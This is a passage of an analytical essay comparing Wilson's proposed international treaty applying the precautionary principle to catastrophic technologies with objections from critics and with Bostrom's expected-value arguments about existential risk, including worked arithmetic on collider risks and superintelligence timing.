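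### Vagueness and speculation

Critics also say that the usual formulations of the precautionary principle are too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) report in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*. Wilson responds to the twenty or more definitions by choosing one form, defining a trigger and naming a body to apply it. This settles the procedure, so states would not have to argue over which definition they had accepted. But Wilson leaves the experts to decide what makes a concern "reasonable" or a risk "acceptable".

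This vagueness does not defeat the proposal by itself. Courts have long applied standards of "reasonable" care, and their decisions have gradually given the word a meaning. Wilson wants annual public summaries of the court's cases and the experts' measures, which could provide a similar record. A defender of the proposal could add a duty to give reasons and to treat like cases alike. Without that duty, a company might not be able to predict from the summaries what the experts would restrict next.

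The larger difficulty is the role Wilson gives to public opinion. He wants it to heavily influence both the level of acceptable risk and the finding of reasonable grounds, and he wants the civil society members of the expert body to "strongly advocate" positions gathered at public events. Letting the public decide how much risk to accept has a good democratic justification. But whether the evidence points to a danger is a factual question, and Sunstein gives reasons to distrust public reactions to it. People overestimate hazards that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and pay little attention to heat waves. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. Wilson reasonably distrusts scientists who assess their own work, but independent scientists could address that concern without making public fear part of the evidence.

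In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword show how much depends on which threats regulators take seriously. They agree with critics that ordinary precaution neglects the value of what people give up, but they defend a rule for cases in which all anyone knows about the probability of harm is that it lies between 0 and 1. Regulators may then rationally prevent a harm if it would be worse than losing the benefit needlessly. Human extinction is worse than almost any such loss, so the rule could justify banning nearly anything that might conceivably cause it. They sometimes require only a logical possibility of harm, which makes their position hard to combine with Gardiner's.

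A German assessment of genetically engineered crops offers a classification that would make Wilson's trigger more precise. "Probabilistic" risks have support from both theory and evidence. "Hypothetical" risks follow from accepted theory, but nobody has the evidence to estimate them. "Speculative" risks have neither a credible hypothesis nor evidence. A treaty could allow restrictions on the first group, require research into the second and leave the third alone. Laboratory escapes of dangerous viruses would belong in the first group. Physicists could still disagree about whether a theory of dangerous particles was credible, but the classification would make clear that this was the point in dispute.

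Wilson's trigger excludes some speculation because it requires available data, but his science courts would readmit some of it because they must hear untestable minority opinions. Fears about the Large Hadron Collider may have been a false alarm of this kind, and his rules offer courts little guidance on recognising others.

### The cost to innovation

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against precaution in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He wants the default to be "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new AI systems. If developers had to prove their technology harmless before releasing it, he argues, they would lose the chance to learn from trial and error, and people would lose products, jobs and economic growth and pay higher prices. He cites historians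 who hold that regulation held back nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States in this way.

He also argues that controls on AI could create existential risks by depriving society of technologies that reduce the dangers it already faces. This is Sunstein's objection applied to AI, and it does not depend on valuing growth above safety. US Vice President JD Vance put the economic complaint more strongly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

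Wilson disagrees with Thierer mainly over trial and error, which Wilson thinks humanity should not rely on for risks of this size. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody would survive an extinction to study it. Thierer also has a point, because most experiments with a dangerous technology do not themselves pose an existential risk, and small failures may teach developers how to avoid a large one. A rule that also prevented the small failures could make the technology more dangerous when it arrived.

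Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for specific AI applications that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. If that is serious enough to justify precaution, a system that could kill millions of people should be too. He and Wilson therefore disagree mainly about how widely precaution should apply and who should impose it.

Three features of Wilson's treaty would limit the burden of precaution. The worst-case rule covers only modest expenses, proponents can lift a restriction by rebutting the concern, and scientists would have to redact dangerous details but could still publish the rest of their work. The redaction rule is the most carefully limited. In the H5N1 case, an American advisory board recommended that the journals withhold details of the experiments. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after reviewing revised papers, and both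 papers appeared in full within months. Redaction would have delayed some scientists who needed the methods, but much less than a ban on publication. It would not have reduced the risk of a leak from the original laboratories.

The right to rebut offers less protection than it appears to. A large company can pay for years of safety studies while a restriction stays in force, but a university group or a new firm may give up. Wilson would also have states cap the number of laboratories doing dangerous work at a level that inspectors can oversee, which could favour established laboratories. A defender of the proposal could add deadlines for the experts' decisions, automatic expiry for restrictions the experts don't renew, and public money for safety research. Wilson proposes none of these, and without them the burden of a mistaken restriction falls almost entirely on the people who want it lifted.

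### Feasibility and concentrated power

Other critics object less to precaution than to a global body that enforces it. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, rejects the assumption that global threats need global government. He thinks states' interests and passions make such cooperation infeasible. He also warns that members of a single body could fall into groupthink and share the same mistakes. Separate states provide redundancy because one can succeed where another fails, and their governments answer to citizens more directly than an international body does. In his view, a global sovereign with modern technology and a mission to save humanity could itself threaten humanity's future.

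Wilson argues that without uniform rules, work could move to unregulated states, and "rogue states" might end up with a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Countries racing each other could also sacrifice safety for speed, and a country that regulated alone might put its own industry at a disadvantage.

Lerner's redundancy argument works well for tasks where one state's success is enough for everyone, such as developing a vaccine or deflecting an asteroid. If ten states work independently on a vaccine and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. But Wilson's treaty mostly concerns preventing releases, where having many separate regulators gives no such protection because one leak can be enough to harm everyone. If each of the ten states has a 10 percent chance of failing to prevent a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 65 percent.

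Lerner's objection about groupthink is stronger. If a single body wrongly cleared a technology, it could clear it everywhere. Wilson could reduce this danger by making the treaty a minimum standard that states were free to exceed, although he calls for "roughly uniform" rules and does not specify whether states could adopt stricter ones. A minimum standard would not help with the opposite mistake, because a technology that the experts wrongly banned would be illegal in every member state.

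To keep the regulator accountable, Wilson proposes public comment, observers at meetings, wide access to information and a vote by which states can overrule the experts. An international court, if states created one, could also take over enforcement, so the body that wrote the rules would not have to punish people for breaking them. With these checks, the regulator would fall well short of Lerner's global sovereign. But citizens could not vote the experts out, and a government whose voters opposed a ban would need many other governments to agree to lift it. Stricter enforcement would also require more intrusive powers. For example, Wilson wants electronic locators on machines that make DNA. Reassuring critics who fear a powerful regulator therefore makes it harder to reassure those who doubt that the treaty would work.

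Thierer argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He therefore doubts that a treaty would work, whereas Wilson thinks the same problem makes one necessary. Wilson's treaty could solve the problem with good inspections if each state were willing to stop as long as it could be sure the others had stopped. But if a state would rather keep going even when its rivals stop, inspections would only reveal that it was cheating. Wilson assumes something like the first case but does not argue for it.

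American policy on biological weapons suggests that even the first case is difficult. According to Wilson, the Bush administration left the talks on inspections because it thought they would be ineffective, harm biodefence research and impose costs on the biotechnology industry. The Obama administration also opposed the plan, arguing that states could easily disguise illegal work as legitimate and that biotechnology was becoming harder to monitor. Administrations of both parties therefore rejected inspections under a convention the United States had already joined. Wilson's treaty would also require inspections, and would cover far more research.

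Wilson's criticism of existing treaties also counts against his own proposal. He faults the two biodiversity agreements because the United States has not joined them, and the weapons convention because it had only 165 parties, so dangerous work could move to a state outside it. By that standard, a new treaty would need almost every country, including the leading developers of each technology. Wilson does not explain why states that declined weaker obligations would accept stronger ones. A supplementary agreement on liability for damage from modified organisms needed 40 parties to take effect. It had two when he wrote and did not take effect until 2018.

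The amendment rule could make the United States even more reluctant to join. Under the Montreal Protocol, which Wilson uses as his model, adding a new chemical requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Wilson would let a majority add an entire technology and bind the states that voted against it. This would keep the treaty up to date, but governments would have to agree in advance to restrictions on industries that may not exist yet.

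In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. An agreement on pathogens alone may therefore have better prospects than one covering all three technologies, although it would be narrower than Wilson wanted.

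Wilson could also have borrowed the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, which gave governments a reason to join. Similar limits on laboratory equipment or advanced computer chips might put pressure on a small country that hoped to attract unregulated research, but they would put much less pressure on the United States, which supplies much of that technology.

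## How does Wilson's argument differ from Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk?

Wilson and Nick Bostrom both want humanity to prevent disasters it could never undo, but for different reasons. Wilson argues that the damage would be irreversible, so states should have a legal duty to act before scientists are certain. Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy an enormous future, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. His argument can also count against restricting technology, because humanity could lose the same future by failing to develop it.

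### The value of the future

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted this with maximin, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Because no action can rule out extinction, he argued, maximin would have people assume the end is near and simply enjoy the time left. Wilson's worst-case rule avoids this result because it requires only affordable steps against a particular danger.

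In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity colonised nearby galaxies, then compared the lives lost by starting late with those lost by never starting. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, quotes his conclusion that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He meant this for risk-neutral total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and judge a gamble by its expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added up).

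In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument does not need other galaxies. Suppose that Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each lives for a century. That makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>-8</sup>, so reducing extinction risk by that amount is worth

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

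or a hundred million lives in expectation. This depends on counting people who may never exist as equal to people alive today, and on trusting the multiplication when the probability is minute and the stakes are huge. Wilson's argument needs neither assumption.

### Irreversible damage and lost potential

Wilson and Bostrom agree most closely about trial and error. Bostrom wrote that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must anticipate new threats and accept the moral and economic costs of acting early. Wilson, who takes his definitions from a volume Bostrom co-edited, uses the same point to justify precaution.

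Wilson calls existential risks "irrevocable" and infers that humanity must take great care never to let one happen. His definition mentions future generations, but he does not estimate their number. This makes his argument easier to accept, since someone who cares only about people alive today can agree with it. But irreversibility does not determine how much prevention is worth. For example, the extinction of an obscure beetle species is irreversible, but few governments would ban a major technology to prevent it.

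Their definitions also classify some cases differently. If people lived comfortably for a billion years but never advanced beyond today's technology, Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe because humanity had lost most of its potential, but Wilson would not, because nobody's quality of life had fallen.

Wilson usually groups global catastrophic risk and existential risk together as "GCR/ER". This is convenient for a lawyer because the same laboratory rules could stop a virus that would kill 10 million people and one that would kill everybody. Bostrom separates the two sharply. In 2002 he described even the World Wars as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, extinction is a billion times worse than a disaster that kills 10 million people. A regulator who accepted that figure would rather reduce extinction risk by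 two in a billion than prevent the smaller disaster with certainty.

Wilson's joint label for catastrophic and existential risks may also make errors harder to notice. Citing a magazine review, Wilson reports that Martin Rees saw a fifty percent chance of human extinction before the 22nd century. But in *Our Final Century*, Rees gave roughly those odds for the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without everybody dying.

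Still, a smaller catastrophe can lead to a permanent one. Bostrom thought a collapsed civilisation might never recover, partly because earlier generations would have used up the most accessible resources. Suppose a disaster killed 10 million people and had a one in a billion chance of causing a permanent collapse. If that collapse is counted as 10<sup>16</sup> lives lost, the chance of it would account for half of the disaster's expected harm. Regulators who accept Bostrom's arithmetic therefore have a reason to take Wilson's smaller catastrophes seriously.

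### Probability and the collider

Under Wilson's treaty, uncertainty about a risk can trigger a legal duty, whereas Bostrom includes uncertainty in a probability estimate and multiplies the estimate by the stakes. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding could not be sure. He calls this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, but warns that stronger versions, such as those about who carries the burden of proof, "can easily become unreasonably simplistic", and Wilson's treaty uses one of those stronger versions.

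The three figures Wilson cited for the Large Hadron Collider illustrate the difference. The smallest is actually an upper limit for an older machine, and the other two are the ends of Toby Ord's range. The calculation assumes 7 billion people are alive, then adds Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss of future lives |
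|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 million | 140 | 200 million |
| 1 in a million | 7,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700,000 | 1 trillion |

Some people might accept 140 expected deaths for a great scientific experiment, but hardly anyone would accept 200 million. Even on these numbers, Bostrom would not have to oppose the collider, because its benefits could also affect the future. At the smallest of the three risks, running it would be better on balance if its discoveries reduced other existential risks by more than 1 in 50 million. Nobody knows how to estimate that benefit, so any exact answer from this method depends on a guess.

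Wilson's test can't be applied until someone sets an acceptable level of risk. All three estimates would pass with a limit of 1 in 1,000, only the highest would fail with a limit of 1 in 100,000, and all three would fail with Adrian Kent's limit of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. Bostrom's method could help to choose the limit. If states would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the limit would be 1 in 7 million if they counted only people now alive, and about 1 in 10 trillion if they also counted 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

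Bostrom thought that disasters from collider experiments seemed impossible under the best physical theories, but that physicists run experiments because they don't know exactly what will happen. He suggested a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews of such experiments in advance, since existing reviews often relied on researchers with a personal stake. Wilson made the same complaint about CERN, but he also wanted a regulator that could stop an experiment.

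### The cost of going without a technology

Under Bostrom's definition, a failure to develop technology can be an existential catastrophe. His 2002 list of disasters includes "technological arrest", in which humanity never overcomes the technical obstacles to a much more advanced civilisation, and a misguided world government that permanently stops progress. On Bostrom's view, an international regulator that permanently stopped AI development could cause the kind of loss that Wilson wants it to prevent.

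Wilson and Bostrom are closer on temporary restrictions. If reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, then proportionally a 50-year ban is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by just five millionths of a percentage point. Few critics of precaution would accept a 50-year ban for such a small reduction. But the calculation assumes that the ban ends and progress resumes, and Wilson's restrictions have no expiry date.

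### Treaties and the order of invention

Bostrom shares Wilson's view that separate national laws are not enough, and in 2002 he called for a framework for international action. But he doubted that any ban could prevent every violation if a technology was profitable and needed neither rare materials nor large factories. He wrote that imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Wilson takes the ozone treaty as a model, but its success is weak evidence that a treaty could control a technology when one violation might cause a catastrophe.

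Bostrom relied more on "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, researchers would develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before anybody could make new biological weapons. A single government can pay for a vaccine without waiting for others to sign a treaty. But it is hard to know which research is protective, as the dispute over the H5N1 experiments showed. Wilson's containment rule partly resembles this approach because the vaccine would come before the virus, and a treaty could make that order binding.

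Bostrom went much further than Wilson on enforcement. If a country refused to regulate a technology that would probably cause an existential catastrophe, and persuasion failed, he thought other states might have to use force. This addresses Baum's question about how to make reluctant states comply, but attacking a nuclear power could itself start a global catastrophe.

### A treaty justified by consequences

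Wilson has also defended international regulation on grounds much closer to Bostrom's. In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (2013), Baum and Wilson measure risk as probability multiplied by harm. They argue that a life has equal value wherever and whenever it is lived, and give special priority to preventing catastrophes that would stop civilisation from eventually colonising space. They conclude that an international regime covering all of bioengineering would help, so the case for a treaty does not have to rest on precaution.

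Baum and Wilson's method also weighs the catastrophic risks a technology creates against those it reduces, which the trigger in Wilson's treaty does not do. For example, an engineered virus could cause a pandemic, while engineered algae that absorb carbon dioxide and produce fuel could reduce the risk from climate change. As a first approximation, Baum and Wilson would promote a technology that lowers total catastrophic risk and discourage one that raises it, though they warn that this does not always hold.

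*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) examines technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but might end civilisation if they failed. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who needed the money to cure an illness might reasonably play. The decision depends on both the chance of losing and how bad life would be without the gamble.

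Baum gives the example of stratospheric geoengineering, in which aircraft or other systems would put particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles last only five to ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks the combination could even cause extinction. But severe warming could also make heat and humidity exceed the limit of human survival across much of the world's land. Under Wilson's trigger, the experts would focus on the danger from geoengineering, whereas Baum would have them compare it with the danger from unchecked warming. Baum does not claim that the comparison always favours taking the risk, and he asks whether any chance of losing civilisation could be small enough to accept.

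### Who decides what the future is worth?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, of which Bostrom is a leading proponent. They argue that it depends on disputed values, including total utilitarianism and the belief that humanity should fulfil its technological potential. Most people have never endorsed these values, and the few scholars who hold them do not represent humanity. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction without defining the problem by those values, and they want decisions about risk to be more democratic.

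In the collider calculation, adding 10<sup>16</sup> future lives makes every expected loss more than a million times larger, so whoever decides to include them influences the result more than most physicists could.

Baum and Wilson offer a partial reply. They observe that concern about global catastrophes does not require valuing everybody equally. A person who counted herself twice as much as anyone else would reach almost the same conclusion, and somebody who discounted the future could still care greatly about a catastrophe that might happen soon. Even without counting future lives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 700,000 expected deaths. This shows that people with many different values have reason to prevent extinction, but not how much they should give up to do so. Wilson's plan to let public opinion influence the acceptable level of risk answers Cremer and Kemp better on that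 point, although future generations could not take part.

### Bostrom's later work

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom moved closer to Wilson in some ways. The hypothesis is that some future set of technologies would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states gained much greater powers to police individuals and to cooperate with each other. Bostrom considers the question open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, because he thinks a disaster of that size would justify drastic prevention.

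Bostrom also supports some targeted restrictions. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that individuals would not need their own machines. This is stricter than Wilson's idea of putting locators on the machines.

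Bostrom calls greater caution and more risk assessment a "weak and limited" strategy on its own, since one careful developer cannot stop careless ones. This supports Wilson's preference for binding rules over voluntary restraint, but it also suggests that Wilson's inspections might not be enough. If any individual could cause mass destruction with common materials, Bostrom thinks prevention might require constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that such powers could help a despotic government entrench itself, and he does not decide whether the protection would be worth that danger. He still holds that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

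Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, moves much further from precaution. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, developing it increases life expectancy when

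(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent.

That simple model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, he often recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could use the pause to test the actual system, and would delay longer if it kept failing. The mathematician Olle Häggström (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*) reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the many scenarios in which Bostrom's model supports launching earlier than would otherwise happen, but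 fits the recommended pause less well.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out the future generations on which Bostrom's earlier case depended. When he posted the paper online, he wrote that he had set aside an analysis based on minimising existential risk and might never complete it. Leaving out future generations greatly raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and that we count lives rather than years of life. If only the 8 billion people now alive matter, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives matter as well, a reduction of less than one millionth of one percentage point is enough.
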